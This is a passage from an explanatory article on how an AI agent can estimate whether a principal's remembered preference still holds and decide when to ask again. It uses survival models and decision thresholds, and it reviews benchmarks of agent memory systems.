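Whether preferences harden or people simply differ starts to matter when the principal changes her mind. If preferences harden, her new preference starts again at the top of the curve, however steady she was before, whereas if people differ, her low rate of change carries over to whatever she wants next. The table gives the chance that her current preference lasts another five years under each explanation, using the earlier gamma formula if people differ and the same pooled curve if preferences harden.

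| The principal's history | If people differ and rates are constant | If everyone is alike and preferences harden |
|---|---|---|
| No change in 40 years | 90% | 90% |
| A first change today, after 40 years | 81% | 50% |
| Two changes in two years, the second today | 20% | 50% |

An agent that confuses the two could distrust the new choice of someone who has changed her mind once in forty years, or rely too much on the latest choice of someone who changes her mind every year.

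The cause also matters when the agent's data come from other people. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of settled and restless principals, whose preferences have half-lives of ten and two years. Of the preferences that last ten years, 47% last another ten. If 90% of the principals are restless, this falls to 33%, because more of the ten-year-old preferences belong to restless people who happened not to change. A curve measured on one population would therefore mislead an agent that serves the other. If everyone were alike and preferences hardened with age, the curve would apply to both populations.

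### Rates that rise with age

A long record may still deserve more trust even if each preference's rate rises over time, depending on how fast the rate rises. Ord considers rates that grow as a power of age, with an unknown multiplier. If the accumulated rate is zt^k, the earlier rule for rates near zero applies with t^k in place of t. So when the density of z is positive at zero, the survival curve has a power-law tail, steeper than the tail for constant rates but still heavy. In the earlier example, where k = 2, survival eventually falls like 25/t².

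Exponential growth removes the heavy tail. Suppose each preference's rate starts at z and grows by a factor of exp(gt). Lasting until t then requires z to be below roughly g × exp(−gt), and the chance of that shrinks exponentially. If z has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 a year and g is 0.1, the averaged curve is

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2(exp(0.1t) − 1))

The effective rate falls from 0.2 a year and levels off near 0.1, even though each individual's rate doubles every seven years. With g = 0.3, it would rise towards 0.3 instead. Ord suggests that exponential growth in the risk of death may explain why people don't show the Lindy effect, without assuming that human life has a fixed upper limit.

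To check for rising rates, the agent can plot the logarithm of the share of preferences still unchanged at each age. A mixture of constant rates gives a line that is straight or flattens out with age. If the line bends downwards at any age by more than chance would explain, some individual rates must be rising. The absence of such a bend proves little, because variation among the rates can hide it. If the effective rate stops falling with age, individual rates may be rising, or they may be constant with a minimum above zero. Data on two preferences from each person would help to tell these cases apart.

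### Rates that are redrawn

People can also become more or less changeable. Someone who was settled for twenty years may retire, move, and start to reconsider many of their preferences. Suppose that at random moments, which the agent doesn't see, a person's rate changes to a new one drawn from the distribution of rates. The preference doesn't change at that moment, but its record up to then gives no information about the new rate.

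Let redraws arrive at a rate of ρ a year, and let R(t) be the survival curve without them. A preference can last until t in two ways. There may be no redraw, or the preference may last until the first redraw, at time u, and then survive the remaining t − u years as if it were new. Therefore

S(t) = exp(−ρt)R(t) + ∫₀ᵗ ρ exp(−ρu) R(u) S(t − u) du

To find the tail, suppose that S(t) is close to C exp(−ht) for large t, with h below ρ. The first term then shrinks faster than S(t) and drops out. Dividing the rest by C exp(−ht) leaves

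1 = ρ ∫₀^∞ exp(−(ρ − h)u) R(u) du

For the gamma spread with α = 1 and β = 5, R(u) is 5/(5 + u). If redraws happen every ten years on average, ρ is 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.99 when h is 0.079 and 1.01 when h is 0.080, so the effective rate settles near 0.08 a year. Without redraws, it would keep falling towards zero. The settled rate approaches the mean rate of 0.2 as redraws become very frequent, and zero as they become very rare.

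The heavy tail disappears because nobody stays unusually settled for long enough to produce it. After a fifty-year absence, the chance that the preference never changed is 1%, compared with 9% if rates are fixed.

The next table shows how far each assumption supports trusting a preference that has long been observed unchanged. In every row, the multiplier or the rate itself has an exponential distribution, as in the examples above.

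| How each preference's rate behaves | Five more years, new preference | Five more years, after 10 unchanged | Five more years, after 40 unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Rises in proportion to age | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Grows exponentially, doubling every seven years | 44% | 56% | 60% |
| Redrawn every ten years on average | 48% | 63% | 67% |

In all four rows, a preference that has lasted forty years is more likely than a new one to last another five. But that chance never exceeds 61% with exponential growth or 67% with redraws, however long the preference has lasted. An agent that assumed constant rates would estimate the chance at 90% after forty years and keep raising its estimate after that.

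How often a person changed her mind twenty years ago predicts her future changes as well as her recent record does if her rate is fixed, but less well if rates are redrawn. With redraws, the correlation between a person's true rates at two dates is exp(−ρ × the gap), which is 0.37 for a gap of ten years when ρ is 0.1. An agent with long records for many people can therefore test for redraws by comparing how well early and recent periods of equal length predict later changes.

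### Illness, new information and end dates

Sometimes the agent knows of an event that makes an old record less relevant. Seriously ill patients' wishes can change with their health and mood, so ten steady years in good health are weak evidence of what the principal would want after a stroke. News can have the same effect. Suppose the hospital's managers turn out to have stolen donations, and 60% of donors usually leave after such a scandal. The principal's ten years of loyalty came before the scandal, so they don't show how she reacts to fraud. If the agent was 75% confident in her instruction before the news, it should now be about 30% confident.

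The agent can check whether a long-held preference is less likely to change by looking at what other people did after similar events. If twenty-year donors left as often as two-year donors, how long someone has donated shouldn't affect the estimate. If the twenty-year donors left less often, the agent can use their rate instead of the overall 60%.

A preference with a fixed end date becomes less likely to last as it gets older. The principal may have promised to support the hospital until it finished a new wing, twelve years after her first gift. When she left after ten years, the instruction had two years left, so it will have lapsed by the end of a five-year absence, whatever the survival curve implies. In pooled data, end dates like this appear as a jump in the rate of change at a particular age or on a particular date. But if the dates differ from person to person, the jumps average out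 into a smooth curve, and the agent can find the end date only by checking the instruction for a date or a purpose.

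## Deciding when to act on an old preference and when to ask again

This year's gift to the hospital is due next week. After ten unchanged years and a five-year absence, the agent is 75% confident that the principal still stands by her instruction. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. Suppose the gift is $5,000, she would consider it wasted if she has changed her mind, and a courier could reach her for $500.

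Let P be the probability that her preference is unchanged, c the cost of asking, and L the cost of acting on an outdated preference. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − P)L. If it asks, it pays c and then does what she wants. It should therefore act without asking as long as (1 − P)L is no more than c, or equivalently

P ≥ p, where p = 1 − c/L

Here p is 0.9. At 75% confidence the expected loss is $1,250, so the agent should send the courier. An agent that assumed her rate of change was exactly 0.2 a year would be only 37% confident and would pay up to $3,160 for the same answer.

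The threshold p depends on the action as well as the preference. If the hospital asked for an extra $600, the threshold would be only 0.17, and 75% would be more than enough. A memory that marks each preference only as "current" or "outdated" can't support both decisions.

The rule assumes that the principal answers accurately. If she chose only between the hospital and a school, and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, hearing "the hospital" would raise the agent's confidence from 75% to 96% rather than 100%, so the question would be worth slightly less.

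The agent could also hold the money back. Suppose this would cost her the equivalent of $2,000 if she still wanted to give. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, make a similar comparison for AI agents that rely on a stored file of facts. They value a check at the smaller of two expected losses: the loss from using the fact if it is outdated, and the loss from ignoring it if it is still true. Writing G for the $2,000, this gives

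value of asking = the smaller of (1 − P)L and P × G

The value of asking is highest, at about $1,430, when P is 71%, and falls to zero as P approaches 0 or 1. If the courier costs $500, the agent should ask only when P is between 25% and 90%. Below 25%, it should keep the money without asking. After a ten-year record, P takes 45 years to fall to 25%, compared with seven years if the rate is known to be 0.2.

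### When the next question is due

Setting the updated survival curve for a gamma spread equal to p and solving for t gives the longest absence the agent should accept before asking:

t = (β + T)(p^(−1/α) − 1)

If the rate is known, the corresponding absence is −ln p ÷ λ and doesn't depend on the record. The table uses α = 1 and β = 5 years for the unknown rate, and λ = 0.2 a year for the known rate.

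| Confidence required, p | New instruction, rate unknown | After ten unchanged years, rate unknown | Any record, rate known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18 days | 55 days | 18 days |
| 0.9 | 0.56 years | 1.67 years | 0.53 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 15 years | 3.5 years |

When p is 0.9, the heavy tail hardly matters, because it delays the first question about a new instruction by only about ten days. Under all six spreads compared earlier, which share a mean of 0.2, the agent first asks between 0.53 and 0.56 years after the instruction. This is long before the curves separate, so the agent never relies on the part of the curve where its assumptions are weakest.

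The record matters much more. When p is high, the interval is roughly c/L divided by the expected rate, so ten unchanged years, which cut that rate to a third, triple the interval. When p is 0.5, the record still triples the interval, but the heavy tail also lengthens the first interval from 3.5 years to 5.

If the principal keeps confirming her instruction, each interval is p^(−1/α) times as long as the last. With α = 1 and p = 0.9, each interval is 11% longer, and over fifty years the agent would ask 22 times, compared with 94 if it treated the rate as known. With p = 0.5, the intervals double each time, and it would ask three times instead of 14. A change of mind shortens the interval. One change in ten years would reduce the interval in the table from 1.67 years to 0.81.

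These schedules count the whole gap between two matching answers as time when the preference didn't change, which overstates the evidence when the gap is long. The agent should therefore lengthen its longest intervals more cautiously than it would by following the formula.

The principal gives once a year, so the agent needs an up-to-date answer only when a gift is due. With p = 0.9, it would ask before each of the first four gifts, and could then make the fifth without asking because its confidence would be exactly 9/10. After that, it could ask only every other year for several years. If it treated the rate as known, it would ask every year indefinitely.

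In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a language-model agent worked through tasks in simulated worlds, using notes that were accurate at the start. Facts then changed without notice, and each check took a step that the agent could have used for its task. When the agent rechecked facts according to published half-lives, it succeeded 68.3% of the time at first, but only 46.7% once the facts changed at very different rates. With the *ERRAND* method, its success stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates. Rough rates may be good enough for ranking memories, but using them to decide what to check can make an agent less successful.

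More checking didn't always help. In the main experiment, an agent that could check as often as it liked, without weighing the value of each check, used 70.7% of its steps for checking. It did worse than the *ERRAND* agent, which could use at most 12%. The *ERRAND* agent also learned any fact it came across during a task without having to check. An agent can similarly learn about preferences that often come up in conversation without asking, so it should save its questions for important preferences that seldom come up.

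### Questions that pay off later

The threshold rule applies to one decision at a time, but asking early also gives the agent evidence of how fast the principal's preferences change, which helps with later decisions. Suppose the courier costs $1,000, so p is 0.8, and the agent has to make two yearly gifts under a new instruction.

When the first gift is due, confidence is 5/6, or 83%, so the agent should act without asking, at an expected loss of $833. By the second gift, confidence has fallen to 71%, so the agent should ask. The total expected cost is $1,833.

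If the agent asks before the first gift instead, it pays $1,000 immediately. There is a 5/6 chance that she hasn't changed her mind. In that case, the agent can make the second gift without asking, at an expected loss of $714. If she has changed her mind, she is probably more changeable than average, and the agent should pay another $1,000 to ask again. The total expected cost is

1,000 + (5/6 × 714) + (1/6 × 1,000) = $1,762

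Asking early saves $71. If the agent knew from the start that each preference had an 83% chance of lasting a year, the two plans would cost the same, so the whole saving comes from learning how fast her preferences change.

A single answer can also help with many later tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes Active Preference Acquisition, which adds up a question's expected benefits over future tasks. In the paper's example, asking a traveller about seat preferences carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each later booking by 0.05, so the total benefit exceeds the penalty only after four bookings.

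Active Preference Acquisition was tested on simulated users with 27 attributes each. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the agent could reuse the answer. Active Preference Acquisition asked about roughly 80.3% of these, compared with about 5.1% for a method that considered only the current task. Once costs were subtracted, asking about everything was worse than asking about nothing.

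The simulated users' preferences don't change, so every later use counts in full. If a preference can change, and an outdated answer is merely useless, a use after t years should count as only S(t) of a full use. Asking is worthwhile if the answer is worth more than three full uses. If the traveller books once a year and the rate is known to be 0.2, four bookings are worth 2.5 uses, and the total passes three at the sixth booking. If the rate is unknown, with α = 1 and β = 5, the total passes three at the fifth. Over fifty years, the answer is worth 4.5 uses if the rate is known and 11.6 if it isn't. The heavy tail can therefore make a long-lasting answer worth much more.

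### Several preferences with one rate

Suppose the principal left ten instructions, each with a 50% chance of lasting five years. If they have separate rates, the chance that all ten last is 0.5 to the power ten, or 0.001. If they share one unknown rate, because some people are simply more changeable than others, the chance is

E[exp(−10 × 5λ)] = 5 ÷ (5 + 50) = 0.09

As with the 100 principals who shared a rate, every number of instructions still in force, from none to ten, is equally likely, so the chance that all ten have lapsed is also 9%. An agent that treated the instructions as independent would greatly underestimate both this chance and the chance that all ten still hold, which matters if a plan works only when all ten do.

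A shared rate also makes each question more informative. If the principal confirms one instruction after five years, the agent's confidence in each of the others rises from 50% to 67%, and if she has changed it, that confidence falls to 33%. After eight confirmations in a row, confidence in the other two reaches 90%, so with p = 0.9 the agent needn't ask about them.

One event can also change several preferences at once. For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after experiences they had planned. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these movements may be noise, but an agent that learns of one changed preference should next ask about others that the same event could have affected.

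Asking about several preferences at once also splits the cost of asking among them. If each of the ten instructions had $400 at stake, no single one would justify a $500 courier. But at 50% confidence in each, the expected losses add up to $2,000, so it is worth sending one courier with ten questions. This total is the same whether or not the instructions share a rate of change.

### Losses with no finite average

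When a preference drifts, the loss from a mistake depends on how far the preference has moved. If the speed of drift is unknown, the forecast of this movement x is a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, whose density falls like |x|^−(ν + 1) when |x| is large. If the loss grows like |x|^k, its average is finite only if k is less than ν. With a normal forecast, the average is finite for every k.

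In the earlier example, with ν = 4 and an average variance of 1 after one year, the average squared error is finite. The average fourth power of the error, which might suit an agent that especially dislikes large mistakes, is infinite, though it would be 3 if the speed were known. The agent can make this average finite by treating errors above some limit as equal to the limit, but the result then depends largely on the limit chosen. The average is 9.5 with a limit of 10 points and 23 with a limit of 100.

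One more reading of the preference would raise ν to 5 and make the expected loss finite, even though the agent would learn very little from it. If losses grow exponentially, the expected loss stays infinite however many readings the agent has. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would mean asking before every action, however much trouble that caused, even a minute after the last confirmation. This is because a shorter absence narrows the forecast without thinning its tails.

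In practice the agent needs a limit on what it can lose. The principal's preferred share must be between 0% and 100%, and she could also require fresh approval for gifts above $5,000. The agent can then base its decision on the most it could lose rather than on the probabilities of extreme drift.

It can also prefer actions it can undo. If the hospital agreed to return the gift on request, and recovering it cost $250, a mistake the principal eventually noticed would cost only $250, so a $500 courier would never be worthwhile. AI agents may find undoing actions difficult. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works, found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting it or recovering from its effects. It describes rollback, which means undoing those effects, as the rarest capability.

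### When the principal cannot be asked

If no courier can reach the principal, the agent has to choose between acting on the old instruction and doing something else. If it can hold the money back, it should give when the expected loss from giving is no larger than the expected loss from waiting:

P ≥ L ÷ (L + G)

With L = $5,000 and G = $2,000, the threshold is 71%. The agent is 75% confident now, so it should make this year's gift. Its confidence falls to the threshold after six years of absence, and after that it should keep the money. If it treated the rate as known, it would have stopped giving after 1.7 years.

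When the agent has to give the money to someone, the old preference can be the best choice even at low confidence. If the agent is 37% confident that she still prefers the hospital, and the remaining 63% is spread evenly over nine other charities, each of those has only a 7% chance of being her present choice.

For a drifting preference, the last known share is still the central estimate in the simple model, but giving too much and giving too little may not be equally bad. If giving a percentage point too much is twice as bad as giving a percentage point too little, the agent should choose the share that has a one in three chance of being too high. After five years, with the average variance used above, that share is about 9.3% of her income rather than 10%. The change is small because most of the forecast lies close to the last known share.

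The agent can prepare if it knows in advance that it will lose contact with the principal. Her last answers have to guide it for the whole absence, so it should ask why she supports the hospital, what would change her mind, and who could decide for her. It can then watch for the events she named, even though it can't check her preference directly.

### How current AI agents handle outdated preferences

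AI agents often act on preferences that have lapsed. *PersonaMem-v3* includes questions asked after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, has ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of its answers when it used a written summary of the user, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves individual stored facts. Coding agents searched the user's history themselves, which can turn up a relevant fact without showing that it is still true, and they relied on the outdated interest in 37% to 40% of answers.

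Retrieval also failed in HorizonBench, where users mention a life event without stating the preference it changed. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten retrieved passages, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. Standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. A question about conversation style, for example, shares few words with news of a promotion.

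An outdated memory can be worse than none. *TEPA* (2026), a study of how agents discard old memories, included a test phase in which users' preferences completely reversed. In that phase, an agent that added memories but never removed old ones succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory.

Lu and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by storing beliefs about the user instead of extracts from the history. Each record in their HabitusMem system contains a claim, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. With two different language models, HabitusMem answered 53.7% and 48.4% of questions about users' preferences correctly, nearly five points more than the best competing memory system in each case. Both models scored higher when they read the full history, at 56.9% and 52.7%.

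People differ in how much they mind questions, so an assistant is also uncertain how much asking will bother a particular user. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four users with different wishes about when an assistant should ask, seek confirmation or go ahead. Some of these wishes changed during the four simulated months, for example after the assistant acted too soon. Memory systems based on retrieval were no better at choosing the right behaviour than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences in the wrong context, such as using a work preference for a family matter.

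None of this work gives the agent a range of possible rates at which a person's preferences might change. The table shows how each paper treats change, and also includes *VitaBench 2.0* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which tests agents on shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users.

| Work | How preferences or facts change |
|---|---|
| *Springdrift* | Confidence halves every 30 days by default |
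| Mullick and Tüzün | Each category of fact has a fixed half-life |
| Wu and colleagues | Each fact has set rates of changing and changing back |
| Li and colleagues, HorizonBench | Each life event has a 15% chance of changing preferences, for every user |
| Wang and colleagues | Users' preferences stay fixed |
| Chen and colleagues | The designers script changes between tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | Records have a status but no rate or probability |

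Karhade comes closest, with a model in which the typical lifetime of stored facts varies between individual patients or articles, and the estimates improve as records accumulate. But the model doesn't cover preferences, and it is meant to rank facts, not to decide when to ask again.

An agent that assumes a fixed rate of change can't learn that a particular user's preferences are unusually stable. If it used a 30-day half-life and required 90% confidence, it would have to ask again every four and a half days, even after a hundred confirmations. To use the gamma formula instead, it would need a prior for each kind of preference and three facts about the user: how long it has observed the preference, how many changes it has seen, and the date of the last confirmation.
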